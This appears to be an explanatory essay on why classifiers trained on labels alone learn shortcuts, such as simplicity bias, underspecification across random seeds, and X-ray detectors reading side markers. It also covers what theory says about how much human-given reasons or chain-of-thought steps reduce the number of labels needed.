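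To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one set of features among the test examples, which breaks their connection with the label. The network was reduced to guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but its predictions were unaffected when all the complex features were shuffled, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The complex features were not too hard to learn, since networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy. For a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later established the bias for such networks using a more general definition of a feature.

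The same thing happened with images. Each image in one dataset showed either a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Replacing a car with a truck did not change their predictions, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

In those datasets the simple feature always predicted the correct label, so a network that used it made no mistakes on the ordinary test. Shah and colleagues therefore tried a simple feature that could predict only 95% of labels, alongside complex features that could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight penalties. Neither combining several networks nor training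 on deliberately altered inputs removed the bias.

The researchers built these datasets to expose the effect, and real features are rarely so cleanly separated. They conjecture that the effect matters more widely. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports a related harm in data without an obvious shortcut. When one group of examples is simpler for a network than another, the network performs worse on the second group.

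People also prefer simple explanations, but their preference may not match a network's. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, found that human participants kept favouring the simpler of two explanations even when doing so hurt their performance, while certain artificial networks did not. So people and networks can differ in how strongly they prefer simplicity, and what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

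In the email filter, "sent at night" is simpler than "P and U" because it uses one feature instead of two, but other measures don't separate them. With the features in the order P, U, L, N, the night rule's sixteen answers are 0101010101010101 and those of "P and U" are 0000000000001111, which are equally complex under the compression measure of Mingard and colleagues. A single straight boundary is also enough for either rule. The safest way to learn which rule training tends to produce is to work out what training does.

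For a network with one weighted sum, the function that training selects can be worked out by hand. Earlier proofs, cited by Shah and colleagues, show that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. If the constant counts as one more weight, training on the six emails leads to weights in the proportions 1 for P, 1 for U, 0 for L and 7 for N, with a constant of −5. Every night-time email then scores at least 2 and every daytime email at most −3, so the network computes "sent at night". N gets the most weight because it separates the two classes alone, while P and U do so only together. This happens without a weight penalty or a bad starting point.

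If a person labels a stranger's daytime request for a password as phishing and adds it to the training set, the same calculation gives weights of 2 for P, 2 for U and 0 for both L and N, with a constant of −3, so the network now computes "P and U". The extra label has the same effect as a rationale would, but only because someone knew that the time of day was irrelevant and chose an email that would show this.

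## What do classifiers trained on labels alone turn out to rely on?

We could calculate which rule training selects for the small email network. Nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights, so researchers train such networks and then test them on inputs on which the possible rules give different answers.

### Identical training, different classifiers

Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held back at random from the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that classifiers with about the same score on this test can behave very differently on other data.

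D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate underspecification with a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, an infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D early in the outbreak, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population ill at once, and the second with about 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which gradient descent started. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients remain infectious.

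The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, varying only the seed and how they drew the starting values. They tested all the copies on ordinary images, artificially corrupted images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

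| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. For the kinds of object that appear in both the ordinary collection and ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of the ordinary images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images.

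But chance explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Every copy had roughly the same weakness, and the seed made it somewhat more or less severe.

The seed mattered more in experiments with language. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task. In one task, the model had to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary test. The researchers then used sentences in which one of the two people had a named profession. Grammar alone identified the right person in these sentences, so gender was a shortcut. The correlation between a model's preferences and the real share of women in each profession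 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so a model could do the task well without relying heavily on that shortcut. Training could reach either a better function or a worse one, and the labels did not determine which.

The team found weaker signs of the same problem in medicine. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more than expected on one of the skin types, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

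D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones where the wrong function scores better on the training data. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' examination, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Every copy of the network should therefore learn the shortcut, whatever its random seed.

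### A COVID-19 detector that read the margins

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they relied on. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, 2021).

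As in the earlier studies, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different places. The 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital, while the 408 positive ones were taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sets therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

The network did very well on held-back X-rays from the same sources, but its predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, which seemed a fairer collection because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on the other collection.

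DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not cause it. The labels might also have meant different things in the two collections, since X-rays chosen for publication are more likely to show visible signs of disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

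To find the shortcuts, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to published figures, and the edges of the image.

A highlighted region might still have little effect on the answer, so the researchers edited the images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image (a drop of 5.63 in log-odds) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (a rise of 13.85). For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much.

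In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a shortcut can dominate a prediction but not how often this happens.

The networks could also learn real signs of disease. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. They concluded that real signs accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, all small variations on one representative design, to allow for randomness in training.

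Testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network that used it could gain accuracy on the external test too.

### Features that people cannot see

A radiologist who looked at the maps could recognise a side marker as irrelevant. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies features that people do not notice. It starts with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its answer.

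They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the worst change δ from a set of small permitted changes:

average of the minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and a tiny change to the pixels can shift it by 1.5 in either direction. An attacker can then lower a dog's value to −0.5 or raise a cat's to +0.5, making the feature point to the wrong animal. The label loss still rewards the network for using the feature because it predicts the label perfectly on unaltered images.

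To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a trained classifier misclassified it, then used the wrong class as the image's label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

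One version of the experiment assigned the new labels at random, so what people see in an image gave almost no information about its label. The other version used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned from what people see in those images would call real dogs "cat" and fail the test on ordinary images.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
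|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All these results are far above chance. Some visible information might have leaked into the randomly labelled set, but such a leak cannot explain the result for the fixed scheme, where a classifier that relied on visible features would choose the wrong class. The hidden patterns must therefore carry information about what ordinary photographs show.

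These patterns are harder to call shortcuts because they also predict the correct label on new images, whereas a side marker on an X-ray predicts the disease only in a badly assembled collection. People object to the patterns because tiny changes to an image can reverse them and because nobody can state them as reasons.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that making models robust and understandable will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Their remedy, however, does not require reasons for individual labels. They built a version of the training images that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier that also resisted small changes to the images. The human prior was one general assumption, that tiny changes to the pixels should not affect the answer.

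### More labels, or better ones?

Collecting more labels from the same source does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut fits the new labels too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data does not necessarily reduce the problem in X-ray classifiers, but less biased data can.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, whose position paper warns that equal training performance can hide different computations, give a mathematical account of when more data help. It applies to Bayesian learning, which weights every setting of a network by how well it fits the data. Suppose the intended solution has a loss per example that is lower by a, but is more complex by b on a measure called the local learning coefficient. After n examples, leaving out smaller terms,

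log-odds in favour of the simpler solution = b × ln(n) − a × n

If a = 0.01 and b = 10, the simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100, after which the intended solution is more probable. If the simpler solution is a shortcut that fits every label as well as the intended solution does, then a = 0, and each additional example makes the shortcut more probable.

Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this is only suggestive. The paper cites an experiment in which small language-model-style networks moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, but in that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised.

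Language-model developers often add training data wherever a new test exposes a weakness. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) doubt that this leads to reliable reasoning. They cite experiments on simple logic problems in which transformers, the networks behind language models, answered new examples from the training distribution perfectly but fell to chance on examples sampled differently. The networks could represent the correct procedure. György and colleagues want developers to aim for correct answers on every valid input, not just a good average. They accept that this goal makes sense only where clear rules define the right answer, which excludes image recognition.

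Better data collection can remove a known shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that test whether a particular irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset. It found that both sharpness and contrast did so in a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

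Group-balanced data go further, by breaking the link between a suspected shortcut and the label. Suppose an email filter's training set has 1,000 messages:

| | Sent at night | Sent by day |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 475 | 25 |
| Safe | 25 | 475 |

The rule "sent at night" is right for 95% of these messages, but it misses every phishing email sent by day. If the developers keep 25 messages from each of the four groups, the rule is right only half the time, so relying on it does not lower the training loss. They could also keep all the messages and give the rare groups more weight in the loss.

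Both methods need someone to suspect that the time of day matters and to record it for each message. They also need at least a few examples in every group. In the American X-ray collection, all the positive images came from one kind of source and all the negative ones from another, so two of the four groups had no examples to weight.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) offers a method for such cases. Its running example is like the cow detector that relies on grass, but the other class is camels, all photographed on sand. One labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show whether the label depends on the animal or the background.

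Their method, DivDis, searches for such rival classifiers automatically. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a complete classifier. All heads must fit the training labels. They must also give answers that are as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used. A person then labels the few inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of these right. The training loss is

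sum of the heads' label losses + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × balance penalty

Mutual information measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. The optional balance penalty stops a head from giving nearly every new input the same label.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could reverse another head's answers while using the same feature. If the unlabelled set contains each of the 16 possible emails once, "sent at night" and "sent by day" disagree on all of them, but each determines the other, so their mutual information is at its maximum of one bit. "Sent at night" and "P and U" have zero mutual information because their answers are independent: half of all emails meet the first rule, a quarter meet the second, and an eighth meet both. One label on a stranger's daytime request for a password is then enough to choose between the night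 rule and "P and U".

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on problems where the shortcut predicted every training label. Given four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods given 128. On Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, it improved accuracy in the worst group by over 15% when the researchers tuned it without background annotations.

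This is strong evidence against the claim that only human reasons can exclude a shortcut. The person supplies a label and doesn't have to know that a shortcut exists. But DivDis needs unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and the rival rules must give different answers on some of them. If cows and grass always appear together there too, a head that detects cows and a head that detects grass will give the same answers. One of the few heads must also learn the intended function.

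Lee and colleagues suggest another way to choose a head when no new labels are available. A person could look at maps of the regions each head uses and pick the one that relies on the animal. This uses a human reason, but the person gives it once per head instead of once per training example.

### Arbitrary functions or predictable shortcuts?

These classifiers all relied on features that did predict the label in their training data, and different networks often relied on similar features, so none of them behaved like a random choice from all the functions that fit the labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This suggests that even features invisible to people are partly shared between networks.

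Some of those features may also be closer to human reasons than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns elsewhere in the image.

Chance mainly affects how strongly a network relies on each feature. In the BERT experiments, even the differences between seeds had a recognisable pattern. D'Amour and colleagues analysed how similarity scores differed across 20 fine-tuned copies and found that the largest pattern accounted for 22% of the variation. At its extremes, this pattern separated copies that treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory from copies that did not. Other errors may be specific to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls some adversarial examples bugs because they exploit blind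 spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

The evidence therefore suggests that classifiers trained on labels alone depart from human reasons in systematic ways, rather than learning arbitrary functions. Someone who knew how the X-ray collections were assembled could have guessed that side markers would be a problem, though not how much a particular copy of a network would depend on them. The sizes of these effects are less certain for current models, since most measurements come from networks trained between 2019 and 2022. BiT, the larger network in the ImageNet experiments, was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every changed set of images, but two copies of it still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet photographs.

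## How much can human reasons narrow the choice, in theory?

In the phishing example, one reason can exclude more functions than all six labels do. Suppose the person who labelled the emails adds that only the password request (P) and the unknown sender (U) matter. A filter that fits this reason gives the same answer to any two emails with the same values of P and U. Those values have four possible combinations, so the filter is determined by four answers instead of 16. Only 2⁴ = 16 of the 65,536 possible functions fit the reason, compared with 1,024 that fit the labels alone.

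The labels and the reason together leave two functions, because the six emails cover only three of the four combinations of P and U. None of the emails is from a known sender who doesn't ask for a password. The rule "P and U" classifies such a message as safe. The other function outputs "phishing" whenever P and U have the same value, so it would block most ordinary mail. If the person also says that phishing needs both signs, only "P and U" remains.

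Annotators more often explain one example at a time. Three such explanations are enough here, provided that the features named in each one determine the answer regardless of the other features. Each row of the table adds a reason to those above it.

| Reason added | Unlabelled emails it settles | Consistent functions left |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 0 | 1,024 |
| "A stranger asking for a password is phishing" | 2 | 256 |
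| "Mail from a known sender is safe" | 6 | 4 |
| "Mail that doesn't ask for a password is safe" | 2 | 1 |

This count assumes the filter applies each reason to every email the reason covers, including emails nobody has explained. Learning theory can be used to estimate how many explained examples the filter needs to learn to do this, and how many fewer labels it needs as a result.

### Reasons as constraints on a model

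*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) does this for reasons that describe how a model should use its inputs. An explanation here is a list of numbers computed from a model h and an input x. A common choice is the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. A person states which values are acceptable for that input, and a penalty φ(h, x) is zero if the model's explanation meets this requirement and positive otherwise. For the first phishing email, the person could require a gradient of zero for the link (L) and the time of day (N).

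The constrained class contains the functions that obey the reasons on average, up to a tolerance τ:

H(τ) = {h in H : average of φ(h, x) over all inputs ≤ τ}

Nobody can explain every input, so the learner works with n labelled examples and k explained ones. It considers only functions whose average penalty on the k explained inputs is at most τ, and picks the one with the lowest training error. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this function satisfies

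true error ≤ best error in H(τ − s) + 2Rₙ(H(τ + s)) + 2√[ln(4/δ) / 2n]

where s = 2R_k(G) + √[ln(4/δ) / 2k]

The first term is the lowest error that any function consistent with the reasons can achieve. In the second term, Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on n examples. The third term allows for an unlucky sample of labelled examples and shrinks as n grows. The usual bound without reasons has the same form, but its first two terms refer to the whole class H.

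The slack s appears because k explained inputs give only an estimate of the average penalty. A function that passes the check may have a true average as high as τ + s, so the complexity term has to cover this larger class. Any function whose true average is at most τ − s is likely to pass, so the theorem compares the learner's result with the best function in that smaller class. G, the set of penalty functions that the models in H produce, is less complex when the reasons are of a simple kind. For penalties between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the square root in s is 0.33 with 20 explained inputs, 0.12 with 150 and 0.05 with 1,000.

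A constraint reduces variance, the degree to which the result depends on which examples the learner happened to see. It can also increase bias, the error of the best function still available. If links help identify phishing, a constraint that forbids the filter from using them may exclude the best filter. Pukdee and colleagues point out that even an imperfect reason can help when labels are scarce, because the drop in variance can outweigh the added bias. As the number of labels grows, both complexity terms approach zero and only the bias remains.

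The reasons must also have something in common across inputs. If what is acceptable for one email is unrelated to what is acceptable for another, knowing that the filter follows the reasons on explained emails doesn't help us predict whether it would follow them on others.

### A worked case with 100 features

For linear models we can put a number on the reduction. Such a model multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds up the results, and its gradient is simply its list of weights. Suppose the weight vector has length at most B and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The standard bound on the complexity is then B/√n. A person now supplies a reference direction, and the model's weights must lie within an angle τ of it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that

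Rₙ ≤ (B/√n) × [p sin τ + (1 − p)/2]

The probability that a standard normal variable lies within √d × sin τ of zero is p. With 100 features and an angle of 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), √d × sin τ is almost 1 and p is about 0.68. The factor in square brackets is 0.68 × 0.10 + 0.32/2, or about 0.23. Because the bound falls with the square root of n, the constrained learner needs only about one nineteenth as many labels to reach a given value of the bound.

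This compares two upper bounds, so the true saving may differ. The formula is also loose for small angles. Its factor rises to 1/2 as the angle approaches zero, even though a stricter constraint can only make the class smaller. If the person gives the direction exactly, the factor for 100 features is about 0.04 by direct calculation.

Few annotators could give a reason that specifies a direction within 6 degrees of the right weights. In 100 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so someone who can get that close already knows most of the answer. In an ordinary rationale, an annotator might say only that ten of the 100 features matter. In the same setting, restricting the weights to those ten features multiplies the bound by √(10/100), or about 0.32, so reaching a given bound takes a tenth as many labels.

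Pukdee and colleagues also study networks with one hidden layer of m units. They assume a reference network and require the model's gradient to stay within τ of the reference gradient. If the output weights sum to at most B in absolute value, their bound improves on the standard one when τ is less than 2B/(3m), which is two thirds of the average weight per unit. In simulations of these networks, 20 inputs with exact gradients clearly helped when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a method that used unlabelled inputs but no reasons did equally well.

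These results have limited bearing on shortcuts because the theorem, like the sample-size formula for labels, measures error under the training distribution. If the rule "sent at night" predicts every label in that distribution, its error is zero, and a reason that excludes it doesn't improve the filter by this measure.

### How much a reason adds to each example

A second approach measures how quickly examples eliminate wrong functions. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) study functions that produce both an answer and a reason for every input. The reason may be a chain of thought, the series of steps a language model writes before its answer, but their theory allows any extra observation. The learner trains on answers and reasons but is scored only on its answers.

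With labels alone, a function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs agrees with a random example with probability 1 − ε. When ε is 1%, such a function survives 100 examples more than a third of the time. With reasons, it has to match the true function h* in both respects, which may happen much less often. Altabaa and colleagues define the information that separates a function h from h* as

I(h*, h) = −ln P(h and h* give the same answer and the same reason)

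For a whole class of functions, I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among those that are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It is therefore the value for whichever of these functions is hardest to detect.

The number of examples needed follows in two steps. Any one of these wrong functions survives m random examples with probability at most e^(−m × I(ε)). There are at most |H| of them, so the chance that at least one survives is at most |H| × e^(−m × I(ε)). This is no more than δ if

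m ≥ [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / I(ε)

The formula for labels alone has ε in place of I(ε). For infinite classes, a complexity measure d replaces the logarithm, and the number of examples scales with d/I instead of d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppose that every wrong function matches the true one in both answer and reason on at most half of all inputs. Then I is at least ln 2, or 0.69. For an error of 1%, each explained example narrows the choice as much as about 69 labelled ones. If each of the 65,536 email functions is paired with one fixed rule for assigning reasons, 21 explained emails are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 1,409 labelled emails.

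I(ε) also sets a lower limit on the number of examples needed. With fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability is at least δ that some function with an error of at least ε still matches everything the learner has received. For δ = 5%, this limit is about 300 examples when I(ε) is 0.01 and about four when I(ε) is 0.69.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. The label records whether the machine ends in a particular state, and the reason is the list of states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the machine perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with reasons than with labels alone. In simulations, it took between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. Reasons were more valuable for longer strings because each list showed more of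 the machine's rules. Most of the benefit came from the early part of each list, so a partial reason was often nearly as good as a complete one.

The gain was smaller for a rule that repeatedly computed a new bit from the previous eight. Each example's reason was the sequence of 16 bits that the rule generated, and its label was the last of those bits. The theory predicted a sixfold gain, and the simulations showed about a fivefold one. In both experiments, the learner knew the exact class of possible rules and chose at random among those that fitted, which is very different from training a neural network.

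I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so explained examples are at least as informative as labelled ones if some function in the class produces all the true answers and reasons. Without such a function, training on reasons can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class in which one function gets every answer right but no function ever gets the reasons right. Every function in the class has a joint error of 100%, so a learner that minimises joint error has no basis for preferring the one with the right answers.

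The same calculation shows what reasons can add when the night rule predicts every training label. More labels from the same source cannot exclude the rule, but the first explained phishing email does if the rule's reason is "sent at night" and the person's reason is "a stranger asked for a password". Altabaa and colleagues extend their measure to cases where training and test inputs come from different distributions. Cases where labels can never exclude the wrong rule support the argument for human reasons better than cases where reasons only reduce the number of labels needed.

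### When any answer can go with any reason

The night rule fails that check only because the reason it gives reveals the rule it uses. Suppose the class also contains a function that outputs "phishing" for every email sent at night but gives "a stranger asked for a password" as the reason. This function matches both the answers and the reasons on all six emails, yet it still doesn't flag a stranger's daytime request for a password.

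Altabaa and colleagues analyse the general case. Let the class contain every combination of an answer rule f from one set and a reason rule g from another, and let the true pair be (f*, g*). Choose an answer rule f′ whose error ε⁺ is the smallest one above ε. The pair (f′, g*) belongs to the class, and its reasons are always correct. It therefore matches the true pair whenever its answer is right, which happens with probability 1 − ε⁺. No wrong pair can match more often, so

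I(ε) = −ln(1 − ε⁺) ≈ ε⁺

For an error just above 1%, I(ε) falls from 0.69 to about 0.01, the value that labels alone would give, and the saving disappears. The reasons could be accurate and detailed and still contain no information about the answer rule. One mismatched pair is enough to remove the saving, because I(ε) depends on the wrong function that is hardest to detect.

At the other extreme, each reason could identify the whole answer rule, in which case I is infinite and a single explained example is enough. Between these extremes, Altabaa and colleagues consider a reason that consists of T independent labelled examples, which makes one explained example worth T labels. Reasons help only to the extent that any function in the class that gives wrong answers must also give a wrong reason on some input.

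This condition is hard to guarantee through a neural network's capacity alone. A large enough network with one output for the label and another for the reason can represent practically any pair of rules, including the mismatched pair for the emails. If the training loss only adds up the errors of the two outputs, a network that learns the mismatched pair gets a perfect score. Something else, such as the architecture or the inductive bias of training, has to connect the two outputs.

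One way is to compute the label from the reason alone. A network could first extract P and U from an email and then pass only those two values to a second stage. The second stage could not use the time of day unless the first stage had encoded it in those values.

Gradient penalties of the kind Pukdee and colleagues study tie the explanation to the answer differently. The explanation is a property of the function that produces the answer, so a network cannot satisfy the penalty through a separate output. But a gradient describes only small changes around one input. A network's output could stay constant when N is near 0 or near 1 and change halfway between them. Its gradient for N would then be zero on every actual email, where N is either 0 or 1, even though its answers depended on N.

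The result for freely combined rules is a worst case. Like other arguments that count functions, it assumes that the learner might pick any solution that fits the data, here any pair of rules. But gradient descent favors some solutions over others, and matched pairs might be easier to learn for a network that shares most of its weights between the two outputs. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models decide by the reasons they give.

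### Can more labels replace the reasons?

Even where steps and answers depend on each other, enough extra labels might serve as well as reasons. Two papers from 2026 compare what learning requires with labels alone and with reasons, for models that build up an answer in steps, as a language model does. One fixed rule takes an input, produces a token, appends it and repeats. The last token is the answer. Because the same rule produces every token, the steps and the answer usually depend on each other, although some classes of rules include ones that ignore the earlier steps.

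In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) assume that each next token is either 0 or 1 and is determined by the text so far. They also assume that the class of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. If the learner sees all the steps, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps T. If it sees only answers, the number can grow in proportion to T but no faster, as Joshi and colleagues had shown in 2025.

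Practically every growth rate between constant and proportional occurs for some class. Seeing the steps of a 1,000-step process might therefore save a factor of 1,000 or almost nothing. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of the class can both distinguish all cases of slower-than-proportional growth from the rest and give a useful bound on that growth.

Real language models choose tokens at random from a probability distribution. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, cover this case. Their learner has to estimate the probability that the final token is 1, and its error ε is the average extra cross-entropy loss compared with the true probabilities. For every class, every number of steps M and every ε up to 1, they prove that

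examples with answers only ≤ (40M/ε) × [1 + examples with steps, at error ε/24]

If a process has ten steps and 100 step-by-step examples would bring the error down to 0.1/24, then 404,000 examples with answers only are enough for an error of 0.1. Both counts are for success with probability 2/3. The second number is large but finite, and those examples need no human reasons.

Nobody could use the learner in this proof, because it tries every possible way of filling in the missing steps for 100 inputs. With ten binary steps per input, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with 302 digits. For each way, the learner trains a predictor as if those steps were real. One set of steps matches what the true process produced, so one of the predictors is the one that real steps would have given. The learner does this with three separate sets of inputs, in case one is unrepresentative, and then uses new labelled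 examples to combine all the predictors into one that is nearly as good as the best.

The extra factor of M/ε is sometimes unavoidable. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a class in which the inputs form a grid with N rows and M − 1 columns, and each cell has a hidden sign that the learner must find. An input's steps give strong evidence about every sign in its row, while its answer gives weak evidence about a single sign. Learning takes on the order of N examples from steps and NM/ε from answers.

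The bound also requires the learner that sees the steps to reach a lower error than the one that sees only answers. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that the penalty has no general limit if both learners must reach the same error. They construct classes in which learning from answers alone takes arbitrarily many times more than M/ε examples. These classes are tailored to the target error, so they don't show that ordinary problems behave this way.

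A more natural class applies the same logistic rule to the last d tokens at every step. With d² steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning takes at most about d/ε examples if they show the steps, and at most about d²/ε if they show only the answers. When d is 100, the second bound is roughly 100 times the first.

These results weaken the claim that human reasons are necessary. For inputs like those in training, enough labels can supply the same information as the steps. The results don't help with a perfect shortcut, because error is again measured on the distribution that the examples come from. They also leave open whether a practical algorithm could extract the information. For the logistic class, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn from the steps, but that none can learn from answers alone if parity is hard to learn from noisy labels, a standard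 assumption in cryptography.

### Parity

A parity function labels an input odd or even according to the number of ones in a fixed subset of its bits. The learner sees labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones without being told which bits are in the subset. If the subset contains 64 of 128 bits, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possibilities.

Labels contain enough information to find the right subset. A label on a random input excludes about half of the remaining subsets, so around 124 labels reduce the number to about one, and a few more make the answer almost certain. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i counts and 0 otherwise. If an input has ones only in positions 2, 5 and 9, the label "odd" means that s₂ + s₅ + s₉ is odd. Each example gives one such equation, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds all 128 unknowns. Kim and Suzuki (2024)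 note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that this takes a number of examples proportional to the number of bits d and on the order of d³ operations.

Gradient descent works by small improvements, and there are almost none to find when learning parity. Two different subsets of the bits give the same label on exactly half of all inputs, even if they differ by a single bit. A guess that is right about 63 of the 64 bits and wrong about one is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss. For typical weights, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The differences shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows, and small calculation errors can hide them.

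Kim and Suzuki prove that a method relying on such gradients does essentially no better than guessing unless it takes more than a polynomial number of steps, meaning more than any fixed power of d. Their proof assumes that the subset grows in proportion to d, that the method sees only gradients averaged over the examples, and that tiny errors in those gradients may take the least helpful form. They cite earlier work showing that stochastic gradient descent, which can use examples separately, can learn parity in polynomial time. The obstacle therefore applies to one broad kind of training, not to every use of labels.

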